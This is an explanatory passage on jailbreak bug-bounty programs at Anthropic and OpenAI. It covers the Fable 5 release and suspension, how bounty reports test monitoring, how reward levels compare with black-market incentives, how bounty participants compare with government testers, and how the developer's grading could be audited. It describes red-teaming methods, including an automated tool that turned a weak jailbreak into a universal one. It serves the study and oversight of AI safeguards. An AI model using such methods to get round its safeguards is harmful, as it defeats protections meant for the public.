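In a later risk report, Anthropic still lists the bounty among its protections for ASL-3 models. Its risk assessment separately covers the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks and how the company fixes them.

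Anthropic also cited its cybersecurity bounty of more than 1,000 hours when it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model publicly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as calling its improved safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

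Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sent the flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The production system in the 2026 paper refused 0.05 percent of requests. The figures are not directly comparable, because a session can include many requests and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. But strict safeguards may help explain why testers found no universal jailbreak.

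Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew the model in response to the US government's export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model. The company pointed out that government bodies, private organizations and its own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That evidence could not settle the dispute, because the directive appeared to concern a narrow jailbreak. A bounty for universal attacks provides little evidence of how many narrow ones exist or how much harm they could do.

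Anthropic's stronger argument was that the Amazon report showed no unusual ability. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained the new classifier and CAISI tested it.

A developer can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra protections in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Bounty results are most relevant to Fable 5.1, because its safeguards have to work against people the company has not vetted.

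OpenAI's bounties have had no comparable public role in its release decisions. The fixed-term bounties began too late to affect those decisions, and the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra rely on automated attacks and outside testers instead.

### Why the programs became permanent

A short campaign suits a developer that wants to test one classifier before launch. But the results go out of date as the developer updates the model and attackers learn new methods. Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 also depended on learning about new jailbreaks after release, and a program that ended before launch could not help with that. OpenAI's short programs left long periods without a new test. More than seven months passed between the start of testing on GPT-5 and the start on GPT-5.5.

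A standing program keeps testing the safeguards that ordinary users face. Anthropic also wants to use its program to test its monitoring, whose classifiers can be slower and more powerful than those that run during a conversation. It cannot easily tell how many attacks the monitoring misses in ordinary traffic, but bounty participants report their successes, so it can check whether the monitoring flagged those exchanges.

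If the monitoring flagged 18 of 20 confirmed jailbreaks, for instance, it missed 10 percent. It might miss a larger share of real attacks, because real attackers have more reason to hide than participants with permission to attack. Bounty traffic also can't show how often the monitoring wrongly flags ordinary users.

The third benefit is that people have a place to report jailbreaks that circulate in public. Anthropic wants them to use one legitimate channel, so that it doesn't have to rely only on its own searches. It also hires companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

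These searches help show whether the bounty pays enough. In May 2025, its rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the maximum was worth $520 an hour if a skilled red teamer needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If black-market buyers offered more, participants would have a reason to sell their attacks instead of reporting them. Anthropic said it would watch for such sales and for a fall in the number of active participants, and might raise rewards or recruit more widely in response.

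### How bounty participants compare with other testers

Anthropic names UK AISI, US CAISI and FAR.AI as outside testers of its classifiers. The table compares them with participants in its closed bounties.

| | Bounty participants | UK AISI and US CAISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Guarded model, target questions and, in some rounds, practice rubrics | Prototypes, models with and without safeguards, classifier scores and internal documents | Various versions of the system; no details in Anthropic's paper |
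| Skill | Varied, with an emphasis on jailbreaking | AI testing and national security | AI safety research |
| Time | Their own, for as long as they think the work is worthwhile | Repeated testing over about a year by September 2025 | No hours in Anthropic's paper |
| Independence | Anthropic sets the rules and pays for results | Government bodies, with access under voluntary agreements | Separate organization; no terms in Anthropic's paper |
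| Publication | Participants need Anthropic's permission | Anthropic has published a summary of their findings | Anthropic thanks it but attributes no findings to it |

With deeper access, the institutes can develop an attack on a model without safeguards and then adapt it as they add layers of protection, so they learn which layer stops it. Anthropic also gave them its list of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, which saved them from rediscovering old flaws.

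The institutes also had time to build an automated system that improves attacks step by step. It turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Few bounty participants could afford to build such a tool without guaranteed pay.

Anthropic considers the two kinds of testing complementary. In its view, bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The institutes' findings don't show how common these attacks would be among ordinary users, who are more like bounty participants than like the institutes' testers.

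Private organizations can offer similar expertise, and a developer can choose specialists in the field that worries it. But if the developer pays them, they may depend on it for future work. A government body is more financially independent, though a voluntary agreement still leaves the developer considerable control over access. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, and said it would share new safeguards for the government to test independently.

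### When the developer judges its own test

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the target questions, decide which answers pass and control what the public learns about the results. They also benefit from a finding that nobody has broken their safeguards, because they can use it to justify a release. They could get that finding without falsifying anything, by choosing questions their classifiers handle well or by interpreting "universal" strictly.

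Rubrics written in advance and checks against the logs provide some protection, and Anthropic has published unflattering results. But Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks earn a reward, and outsiders cannot see the reports it rejects.

Outside testing partly checks a bounty's result. If an institute finds a universal jailbreak soon after a bounty found none, the bounty's result should carry less weight, but still no outsider has checked how the bounty's submissions were graded.

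A shared severity scale, like the one Anthropic is drafting with other companies, would make some judgments easier to compare, and the rule against lowering a provisional rating limits one kind of bias, but the developer could still choose low scores at the start. Under the draft, an attack that gives no new capability gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on, so whoever compares the jailbroken model with existing tools has great influence over the rating.

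Outsiders can check some of these comparisons. Anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models can test Anthropic's claim that those models could find the vulnerabilities in it. The dispute covered in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* was harder for outsiders to settle, because Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples, and an independent reviewer would need the company's logs to confirm that.

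An outside auditor could examine the bounty itself. The developer could give the auditor the questions, rubrics and pass marks before testing starts, so that any later changes would be noticed. After testing, the auditor could grade a random sample of rejected reports without knowing the developer's decisions. If 30 reports contained no wrongful rejections, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 10 percent. Since even one mistake could hide a universal jailbreak, the auditor should also read every report that came close to passing. In 2024, that would have meant reading nine reports with answers to more than six questions.

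The auditor could publish the number of reports, the hours worked and any disagreements over grading without releasing prompts or dangerous answers. AISI and CAISI already handle sensitive material from both companies, so one of them could do this work. It should use staff who don't help design the safeguards, because otherwise it would partly be judging its own advice.
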